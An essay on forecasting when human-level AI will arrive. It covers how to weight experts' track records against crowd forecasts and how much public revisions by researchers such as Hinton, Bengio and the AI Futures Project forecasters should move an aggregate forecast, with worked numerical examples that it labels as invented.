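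*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, within its model, that moving a pooled forecast slightly away from 50% (extremizing) is more likely to improve it than to harm it. But extremizing does harm when the forecasters are already overconfident. Metaculus staff found that it made overconfidence worse on some of the numerical AI questions that the crowd had got most wrong. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share a lot of information, the best combined forecast can be closer to the base rate than the average forecast is. They tested their method on computer models' forecasts of loan defaults and faulty used cars, so it may work less well for people's forecasts.

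### Whether skill carries over

A good record in one subject may be weak evidence of skill in another. Brooks's predictions about driverless cars were mostly right, but he did not foresee language models. The simplest correction is to multiply the share of the measured difference that remains after shrinkage by r, the correlation between skill on the old questions and skill on the new one. If r is 0.5 and k is 50, the share for a scientist with five scored predictions falls from 9% to 4.5%.

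The value of r is particularly hard to know for long-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term proxies for them are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best attempt so far to connect short-term accuracy with long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

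The long-run outcomes are unknown, so the tournament can't show whether accurate short-run forecasters are also accurate about the long run. It does show that accurate and inaccurate forecasters did not hold consistently different views about long-run risk. Siding with the better forecasters therefore can't settle that dispute, because they are on both sides. The questions due in 2030 will at least show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

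### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to know whether, by the end of 2031, software will read most of the CT scans in at least one country without a doctor checking the results. All the figures here are invented. Similar predictions have come true one time in ten, and the median forecast of 200 people on a forecasting platform is 30%. Three experts have also given forecasts: a laureate, a laboratory head, and a roboticist known for scepticism.

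Other people averaged a Brier score of 0.20 on the questions the experts had answered before. Those questions were mostly about benchmark scores, so r is 0.5, and k is 50. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to their expected Brier score. This rule is simple but probably not the best one.

| Expert | Forecast | Scored predictions | Average Brier score | Share of difference kept | Expected Brier score | Weight |
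|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate | 80% | 5 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 0.195 | 33.4% |
| Laboratory head | 50% | 20 | 0.22 | 14.3% | 0.203 | 32.2% |
| Roboticist | 10% | 50 | 0.16 | 25% | 0.190 | 34.4% |

The laureate has by far the best raw score, but the roboticist has the best expected score, because a moderate advantage over 50 predictions is stronger evidence than a large one over five. The weights are still almost equal.

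The experts' log-odds are 1.39, 0 and −2.20. Their weighted average is −0.29, which is 43%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three experts are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent forecasters. With the same correlation, the crowd of 200 is worth about 2. The crowd's log-odds are −0.85, so the combined figure is

(1.5 × −0.29 + 2 × −0.85)/3.5 = −0.61,

or 35%. This leaves out any push away from the base rate. The formula would support one if everybody were well calibrated, but they may not be, and the base rate is itself a guess.

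Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| k is 10 or 100 | 35% |
| Raw records set the weights, with no discount for luck or relevance | 38% |
| Laureate gets twice the weight of each other expert | 40% |
| Experts' errors are independent | 37% |
| Experts' errors are identical | 34% |
| Average probabilities, not log-odds | 37% |
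| Roboticist says 1%, not 10% | 28% |
| Crowd and laureate only | 47% |
| Crowd only | 30% |
| Push 1.5 times as far from 50% | 29% |
| Push 1.5 times as far from the 10% base rate | 55% |

The details of the track records hardly change the answer here. Taking the raw scores at face value moves it by three points, and doubling the laureate's weight moves it by five. The choice of experts matters more, since a reader who had heard only from the laureate would end up at 47%. The largest difference is between the two ways of pushing the forecast, which depend on the base rate and not on anyone's reputation. An analyst would therefore gain more from finding a good base rate than from refining the experts' scores.

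### Ignoring individuals altogether

In this example, someone who ignored the three experts would forecast 30% instead of 35%. If 35% is the true probability, the mistake adds an average of (0.35 − 0.30)² = 0.0025 to the Brier score. That is a very small increase in error, and ignoring the experts saves work and removes the temptation to pick a favourite. In the persuasion tournament, the crowd's median and simple trend extrapolation both did better than the typical individual. Sarma and colleagues also see predictive value in trends in computing power and investment.

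Cooke argues the opposite, that we should look for "better experts not bigger crowds". On his 40 panels, averaging the experts' best estimates was barely more accurate than picking an expert at random. But a few very large errors dominate that result, including one estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Nobody can be that wrong about a probability, because it must lie between 0% and 100%, so his warning applies more to estimates of revenue or computing power than to yes-or-no questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) recommends a compromise, a small crowd of people chosen for their accuracy. For AI, that seems better than a single laureate or everyone who has an opinion, provided the members don't all come from the same few laboratories.

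A better reason to listen to eminent researchers is that they may explain something. Suppose the roboticist says 10% because every country with enough scanners legally requires a doctor's signature, and none plans to change that before 2032. If that is true and the crowd had missed it, the forecast should fall well below 35%, perhaps below 10%. The roboticist's track record is irrelevant, because anyone can look up the law. Dan Mayland's point about the Clay Institute's two-year rule was this kind of explanation, and it mattered more to how the 2027 question would resolve than any mathematician's estimate.

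Reasons can also show what would change somebody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Averaging the two would have hidden the disagreement, so they looked for questions due by 2030 whose answers would shift their views the most. Moving from 0.12% to 20% would take strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 200, but readers can use the questions to see which developments to watch for.

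When an expert gives a reason that can be checked, a reader should check it and change the forecast accordingly. Anybody could look up the two-year rule, for example. But the LEAP respondents who doubted AI's creativity relied on a theory that nobody could check at the time. If an expert's reason is a theory that only time can test, the expert's number should get roughly the same weight as any other well-informed person's.

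## What a public change of mind should do to an aggregate forecast

In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less, according to Futurism. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he left his part-time job at Google at the beginning of May so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. It isn't obvious how an aggregate forecast should account for news like this. Hinton's revision might be important new evidence, or he might have been reacting to the same chatbots as everyone else.

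### The revisions of 2023

Hinton explained his reasons at a conference that week. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. But language models with far fewer connections than a brain seemed to know a thousand times as much as any person, and they were starting to do commonsense reasoning. Copies of a model can also share whatever one copy learns, which people can do only slowly.

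Yoshua Bengio changed his estimate in the same months and described the process in more detail. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that when ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more and more impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that little had changed except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the reasoning ability he thought they lacked.

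For comparison, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had thought AI would take hundreds of years, according to the chapter list of an interview in Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him*. He gave no new date. Part of his change also came earlier than it appeared to, since he had told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him. Soon after the interview became widely known, The Decoder (2023) quoted him calling it a deep mistake to treat systems that know only text as perfectly reliable authorities. This is consistent with his changed view, because a system can be unreliable and still be on its way to overtaking people.

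| Researcher | Earlier view | View in 2023 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 20 to 50 years, or 30 to 50 | 5 to 20 years | What GPT-4 knew; copies share what they learn |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | ChatGPT, GPT-4, his own research |
| Hofstadter (for comparison) | Hundreds of years | No date | Speed of recent progress |

Even the "before" figures are uncertain. Hinton told CBS that his earlier estimate was 20 to 50 years, but Analytics India Magazine reported it as 30 to 50. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate committee that he had previously expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, which is sooner than "centuries". People often reconstruct what they used to believe, so an old interview or paper is a better starting point than the speaker's memory.

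Hinton and Bengio gave the same range with different levels of confidence. Hinton said at the time that he had little confidence in his dates, and in a lecture the following year he put the probability that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5. Bengio was 90% confident. If each had previously given human-level AI within 20 years a 10% chance (an invented figure), Hinton's odds would have risen from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, and Bengio's to at least 9:1, a factor of at least 81. The Algorithmic Bridge criticized discussions of Hinton's fears for considering how afraid he was and how many experts agreed, but ignoring how sure he was.

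### What they have said since

Hinton's later statements have changed less than the headlines suggest. In 2023 he estimated that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he told CBS it would take 4 to 19 years, which means 2029 to 2044. The range had moved a year later, although PPC Land called the change a significant acceleration. He also said there was a good chance of AI surpassing people within ten years, which may be a real change.

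In December 2025 Hinton said he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because progress had been even faster than he expected (Fortune, 2025). He said the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. But the pace had already quickened. In August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time had been about 210 days (seven months) historically and about 135 days so far in 2025. Anyone following the measurements already had more recent evidence than Hinton cited.

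Bengio said in October 2025 that major risks from AI could appear in five to ten years, according to Fortune (2025). This is a warning about harm, so we can't infer from it whether he had changed his predicted date for human-level AI.

Yann LeCun's position is less clear. Bengio told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. That is a colleague's summary, and LeCun's own statements since then sound quite different. At a 2026 summit in India, when asked about the arrival of superintelligence, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026)). Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, so his answer and Bengio's summary could both be true.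 LeCun has for years rejected the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and he called it "complete BS" in a talk reported by Brown University (2026).

### Forecasters who record every move

The best records of people changing their minds come from forecasters who aren't eminent researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each thought AI had a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last two rows come from the group's later updates.

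| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the group's authors | (the same) |

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was a few months later than it had been in November. By April, both men had moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to four, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

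The largest move came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large contribution from AI below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

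A reader who had copied each of these revisions into an aggregate forecast would have postponed its predicted date in January and had to undo the change by April. The group's measure of real progress also changed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, a figure raised to about 75% when more data came in. When people revise every quarter, changes of a few months are mostly noise for anyone else. November's revision was different because the group could name a specific result that its model had nearly ruled out.

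One forecaster's change of mind can be a reason for others to move in the opposite direction. In late 2024 and early 2025, Lifland and a colleague were developing a new forecasting model. Early versions helped to move Lifland's forecast earlier, from 2035 to 2032, while the argument behind the model moved Kokotajlo's later, from 2027 to 2028. The same work moved both forecasts towards the years around 2030, from opposite sides. So a forecaster whose median was 2050 should not have moved later on hearing that Kokotajlo had. If the argument was good enough to shift Kokotajlo, it was probably a reason for that forecaster to move earlier.

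Epoch AI argues that the respondents to its survey of forecasts for 2025 had little reason as a group to change their views after seeing the results, but that individual respondents might, since they started from different beliefs. Two people can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress toward it.

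### Whether other people's forecasts moved

AI researchers' forecasts moved much earlier around the time of Hinton's announcement. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. But between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, more than 27,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Bengio and Hofstadter spoke out as well as Hinton. We can't tell from the survey how much of the 13-year shift any one of these caused.

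The AI Futures Project's records suggest that Hinton's announcement had little effect on people who already followed the subject closely. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 both five months before the announcement and six months after it. Lifland's moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, but he attributes this mainly to faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, and to another forecaster's analysis. These two specialists may not be typical, and daily forecasts from a large platform would be a better test, because any effect of Hinton's announcement would appear in the days after 1 May, while an effect of GPT-4 would start on 14 March.

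Most forecasters don't change their minds much in a typical year. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

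About 195 panelists kept their answers the same, 40 raised them and 29 lowered them. A journalist could have written a convincing article about experts expecting more from AI by interviewing some of the 40, or about experts expecting less by interviewing some of the 29. The question was about AI's impact, so the answers don't show whether the panel expected human-level AI any sooner.

### The size of the update

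A forecaster can treat a public revision like any other evidence. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of announcing an earlier date if human-level AI will arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance if it won't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An aggregate forecast of 20% for arrival by 2035 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, which raises the forecast to 27%.

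Nobody has scored enough revisions to measure this ratio, so forecasters have to judge it themselves. The older record isn't encouraging. I. J. Good, for example, revised his date for an intelligence explosion by far too little. Trying several values is sensible. A ratio of 1.2 raises a 20% forecast to 23%, a ratio of 2 raises it to 33%, and a ratio of 3 raises it to 43%.

The change in a researcher's own odds, perhaps a factor of nine for Hinton or 81 for Bengio, is the wrong amount by which to adjust an aggregate forecast. It reflects how the researcher responded to all the evidence they saw. They might have overreacted, and listeners had already seen much of the same evidence.

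#### Public and private evidence

Most of the evidence that persuaded Hinton and Bengio was public. By May 2023 any forecaster could have tried GPT-4, and many had already done so and raised their forecasts. If they raise them again because GPT-4 impressed Hinton, they count the same evidence twice.

A ratio of 1.5 adds its natural logarithm, 0.41, to the log-odds of the forecast. If the aggregate already reflects half of the evidence behind the revision, the revision should add only half of that, or 0.20. This is the same as using a ratio of √1.5, or 1.22, and it raises the forecast from 20% to 23%. If the aggregate already reflects all of the evidence, the forecast stays at 20%.

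The speaker's stated reasons are the best guide to the right fraction. Bengio gave three reasons for his new date. Two of them, ChatGPT and GPT-4, were available to everyone, and the third was his own research, which only specialists could judge. Hinton's argument that digital systems can share knowledge was new to many listeners, but they could evaluate it themselves once he stated it. The argument is also more about how far machines will surpass people than about when they will catch up, and Bengio used it that way.

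The AI Futures Project's November revision needs the same care. The group says METR's report was its biggest single source of evidence. Somebody who has already raised their own forecast after reading that report should adjust it further only for what the group's modelling adds. A third person who hears about both forecast changes, and then reads a newspaper article about the group's revision, has encountered METR's estimate three times.

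A forecaster can also double count the revision if the researcher is already part of the aggregate. Suppose the aggregate averages the log-odds of ten people, and the researcher, one of the ten, moves from 10% to 50%. That raises the average from 20% to 24%. In a crowd of 200, it raises it to 20.2%. Applying a likelihood ratio to the new average would count the revision again, so the forecaster should choose one method. The likelihood ratio is better if the crowd is large and the researcher knows something the others don't, because averaging would barely change the forecast.

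#### When one revision leads to another

If three revisions each multiply the odds by 1.5, together they multiply them by 1.5³, or 3.4, and raise a 20% forecast to 46%. This is correct only if the three researchers changed their minds for separate reasons. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of forecasters counts them as 1.5 independent researchers, and the forecast rises to 31%. If two of them were following the first, the three revisions count as one, and the forecast rises to 27%.

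People who change their forecasts after someone else does sometimes acknowledge the influence. In August 2025, the day after talking with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo announced a median forecast of the end of 2029 and recommended Greenblatt's account of the evidence, so most of the weight should go to Greenblatt's reasoning. Hofstadter discussed Hinton's possible regrets in a 2023 interview, so he at least knew of Hinton's earlier change of mind, although Hofstadter's own worries went back much further.

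Bengio's revision is a less obvious case. He cites Hinton's argument about digital hardware but attributes his new date to the chatbots and his research, so he might have reached the same date if Hinton had said nothing. The two revisions still overlap heavily because GPT-4 prompted both. Forecasts based on the same demonstration can be as redundant as forecasts copied from one another, even if the forecasters never speak.

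#### The people who did not move

Journalists report when a famous scientist changes their mind, but rarely when one doesn't. To see how much this matters, suppose 20 eminent researchers decide independently, and each has a 22.5% chance of announcing an earlier date this year if H is true and a 15% chance if H is false. The likelihood ratio for any one announcement is again 1.5.

A forecaster who chose one of the 20 researchers in advance, and then saw that person change their mind, could raise the forecast from 20% to 27%. A newspaper reader should raise it less, because the newspaper will report whichever researcher changes their mind. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 99.4% if H is true and 96.1% if it is false, a ratio of 1.03, so the reader's forecast should rise only to 20.5%.

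Now suppose that three of the 20 revise and 17 don't. Each person who doesn't revise is slight evidence against H, with a ratio of 0.775/0.85, or 0.91. The combined ratio is

1.5³ × 0.91¹⁷ = 0.70,

which lowers the forecast to 15%. Someone who heard only about the three would have raised it to 46%. Three out of 20 is 15%, exactly the share to expect if H is false.

The figures are invented, and real researchers influence one another. But the calculation shows why the LEAP panel's repeated question is more useful than a collection of interviews. The institute knew whom it had asked, so it could count the people whose answers didn't change.

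#### Interest and earlier commitment

A statement is usually stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. If a reluctant researcher has a 10% chance of announcing an earlier date when H is true and a 4% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 and a 20% forecast rises to 38%. A company head who is raising money might have a 60% chance when H is true and a 50% chance when it is false, so the ratio is 1.2 and the same forecast rises to 23%.

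Bengio's revision was plausibly reluctant. He writes that researchers find it painful to consider that their work may have contributed to something very destructive, and that they tend to look for reassuring arguments instead. In 2019 he read a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of advanced AI. He understood the arguments, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. In 2023 he had to accept that he had been wrong about that course as well as about the date.

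Hinton's case is more mixed. He left a job to speak, but he was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving. His warning also brought him a large new audience. He had little obvious financial reason to exaggerate, which counts somewhat in his favor but doesn't make his dates more accurate.

People who resist a conclusion tend to accept it late, after everyone else has seen the evidence. Hofstadter's reversal was striking, but by the summer of 2023 the progress that had shaken him was common knowledge. A forecaster who assigns a large likelihood ratio to a reluctant person's change of mind may therefore also need to discount it heavily for evidence the aggregate already reflects.

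A scientist's interests can change after a public change of mind. Bengio launched a nonprofit for safer AI in June 2025 with $30 million in funding, so he would now find it awkward to announce that human-level AI is a century away. LeCun has more at stake, because his new company has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models. We would expect him to keep rejecting language models whether he is right or wrong, so his continued rejection should move a forecast very little. If he announced that they would be enough for human-level AI after all, that would deserve far more attention than another confident statement from somebody who sells them.

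### Revisions that are only changes of wording

A reader should first check that the researcher's old and new predictions are about the same event. In 2023 Hinton gave CBS a date for "general purpose AI", while in his 2024 lecture he spoke of AI "smarter than us". A careful scorer can't assume these are the same event.

Journalists made a different mistake with the AI Futures Project. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that its forecasters had postponed their date for superhuman AI. The newspapers compared the scenario's 2027, the most likely year, with the output of the group's new model, which used Lifland's settings by default. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of around 2030, which suggested a delay of about three years. His median in April 2025 had already been 2028, so the real delay was about two years. The extra year came from comparing a most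 likely year with a median.

A forecast date can also change because the forecast's assumptions changed. The group's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and its earlier forecasts were less clear about this. Adding that assumption makes the date earlier even if the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

Sometimes a scientist changes their mind about what to do without changing their probability estimate. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who put the chance at 10%, thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Either man could have adopted the other's policy without changing his forecast. When a scientist resigns, signs a letter or calls for regulation,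 the reader needs to know whether they have changed their forecast, their view of what to do, or both.

A forecaster can change their mind and still give the same date. Shane Legg named almost the same date for human-level AI in 2025 as in 2011. If he had only updated his 2011 probability distribution to rule out the years that had passed without human-level AI, its median would have moved to late 2030. He stayed close to his original date instead, so he had become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

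### Predictable revisions

In general, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects to move in a particular direction should therefore move now. If the forecast is 20%, and the forecaster thinks next month's model is equally likely to raise it to 30% or leave it at 20%, the forecast should already be 25%. It should then fall if the new model disappoints.

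The same holds for other people's revisions. The AI Futures Project's April update mentions that some respected researchers at AI companies still expected AI research to be automated soon. It gives this a little weight because if nobody at the companies thought coding could be fully automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance of hearing such optimists if coding will be fully automated by then and an 80% chance if it won't. Hearing them raises a 20% forecast to 23%. Hearing none would lower it to 6%, a larger change because optimism from AI companies is likely either way.

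A run of surprises in one direction suggests that somebody is adjusting too slowly. Hinton said in April 2025 that AI had developed faster than he thought, and said much the same in December. Anyone who heard the first statement could reasonably have expected the second, and should have allowed for it. Todd found that most forecasts since early 2025, including his own, had underestimated the pace of AI progress. He corrected his method by the end of that year, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Correcting the method worked better than making a small adjustment after each new result.

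Changes in a median date are harder to interpret than changes in a probability. When a year passes without human-level AI, a forecaster should rule out that year, which pushes the median slightly later, as in Legg's case. Occasional breakthroughs then move it earlier by a larger amount. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore move the median slightly later several times in a row, then much earlier. Kokotajlo's record since the start of 2025 has roughly this pattern, so the delays alone don't show that he was careless. His probability for a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2030, is a fairer test because it shouldn't drift in a predictable direction.

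### How special a pioneer's reversal is

Some people think that when the founder of a field reverses position, everyone should take it very seriously. The founder knows how earlier systems failed and can tell whether a new one has overcome the problem. Bengio had argued in his own papers that language models lacked the ingredients for deliberate reasoning, and his first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for mistakes. When someone who had explained why a system shouldn't work is persuaded that it does, that is better evidence than the approval of someone who always expected it to succeed.

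But a reversal also shows that at least one of the scientist's two forecasts was poor. Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades and still expected human-level AI much later than they do now. Their expertise may help them judge what GPT-4 can do, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a different task, and their record at it was no better in 2023 than in 2022.

The opposite view is that only the underlying evidence should count. If a listener knows everything that changed the researcher's mind and can judge it as well as the researcher can, the change of mind adds no further evidence and has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. On this view, the right response to Hinton's announcement was to study GPT-4 and his argument about digital copies, and to ignore his credentials.

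That is logically correct, but few listeners meet both conditions. A legislator can't tell whether a chatbot's reasoning is a trick, or judge whether Bengio's new training method is likely to work. For such people, the revision summarizes evidence they can't examine, so ignoring it would waste information.

The second view seems closer to the truth for aggregate forecasts, because the people who contribute to them have usually followed the field and tried the models. For such a crowd in May 2023, a ratio of 1.1 or 1.2 for Hinton's announcement would have been reasonable, moving a 20% forecast to 22% or 23%. A ratio of 1.5 would suit an announcement by a researcher who had seen an important unpublished result. A much higher ratio needs a specific reason that other people can check, and forecasters would then be updating on that reason rather than on the announcement.

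A forecaster can estimate how much weight a scientist's name adds to an argument by imagining that an unknown graduate student had posted the same argument on the same day. Hinton's point about copies sharing knowledge would have been just as good. Bengio's belief that his new training method might supply the missing reasoning would have deserved less weight from the student, because most readers can't judge such a method and Bengio had helped invent successful ones.
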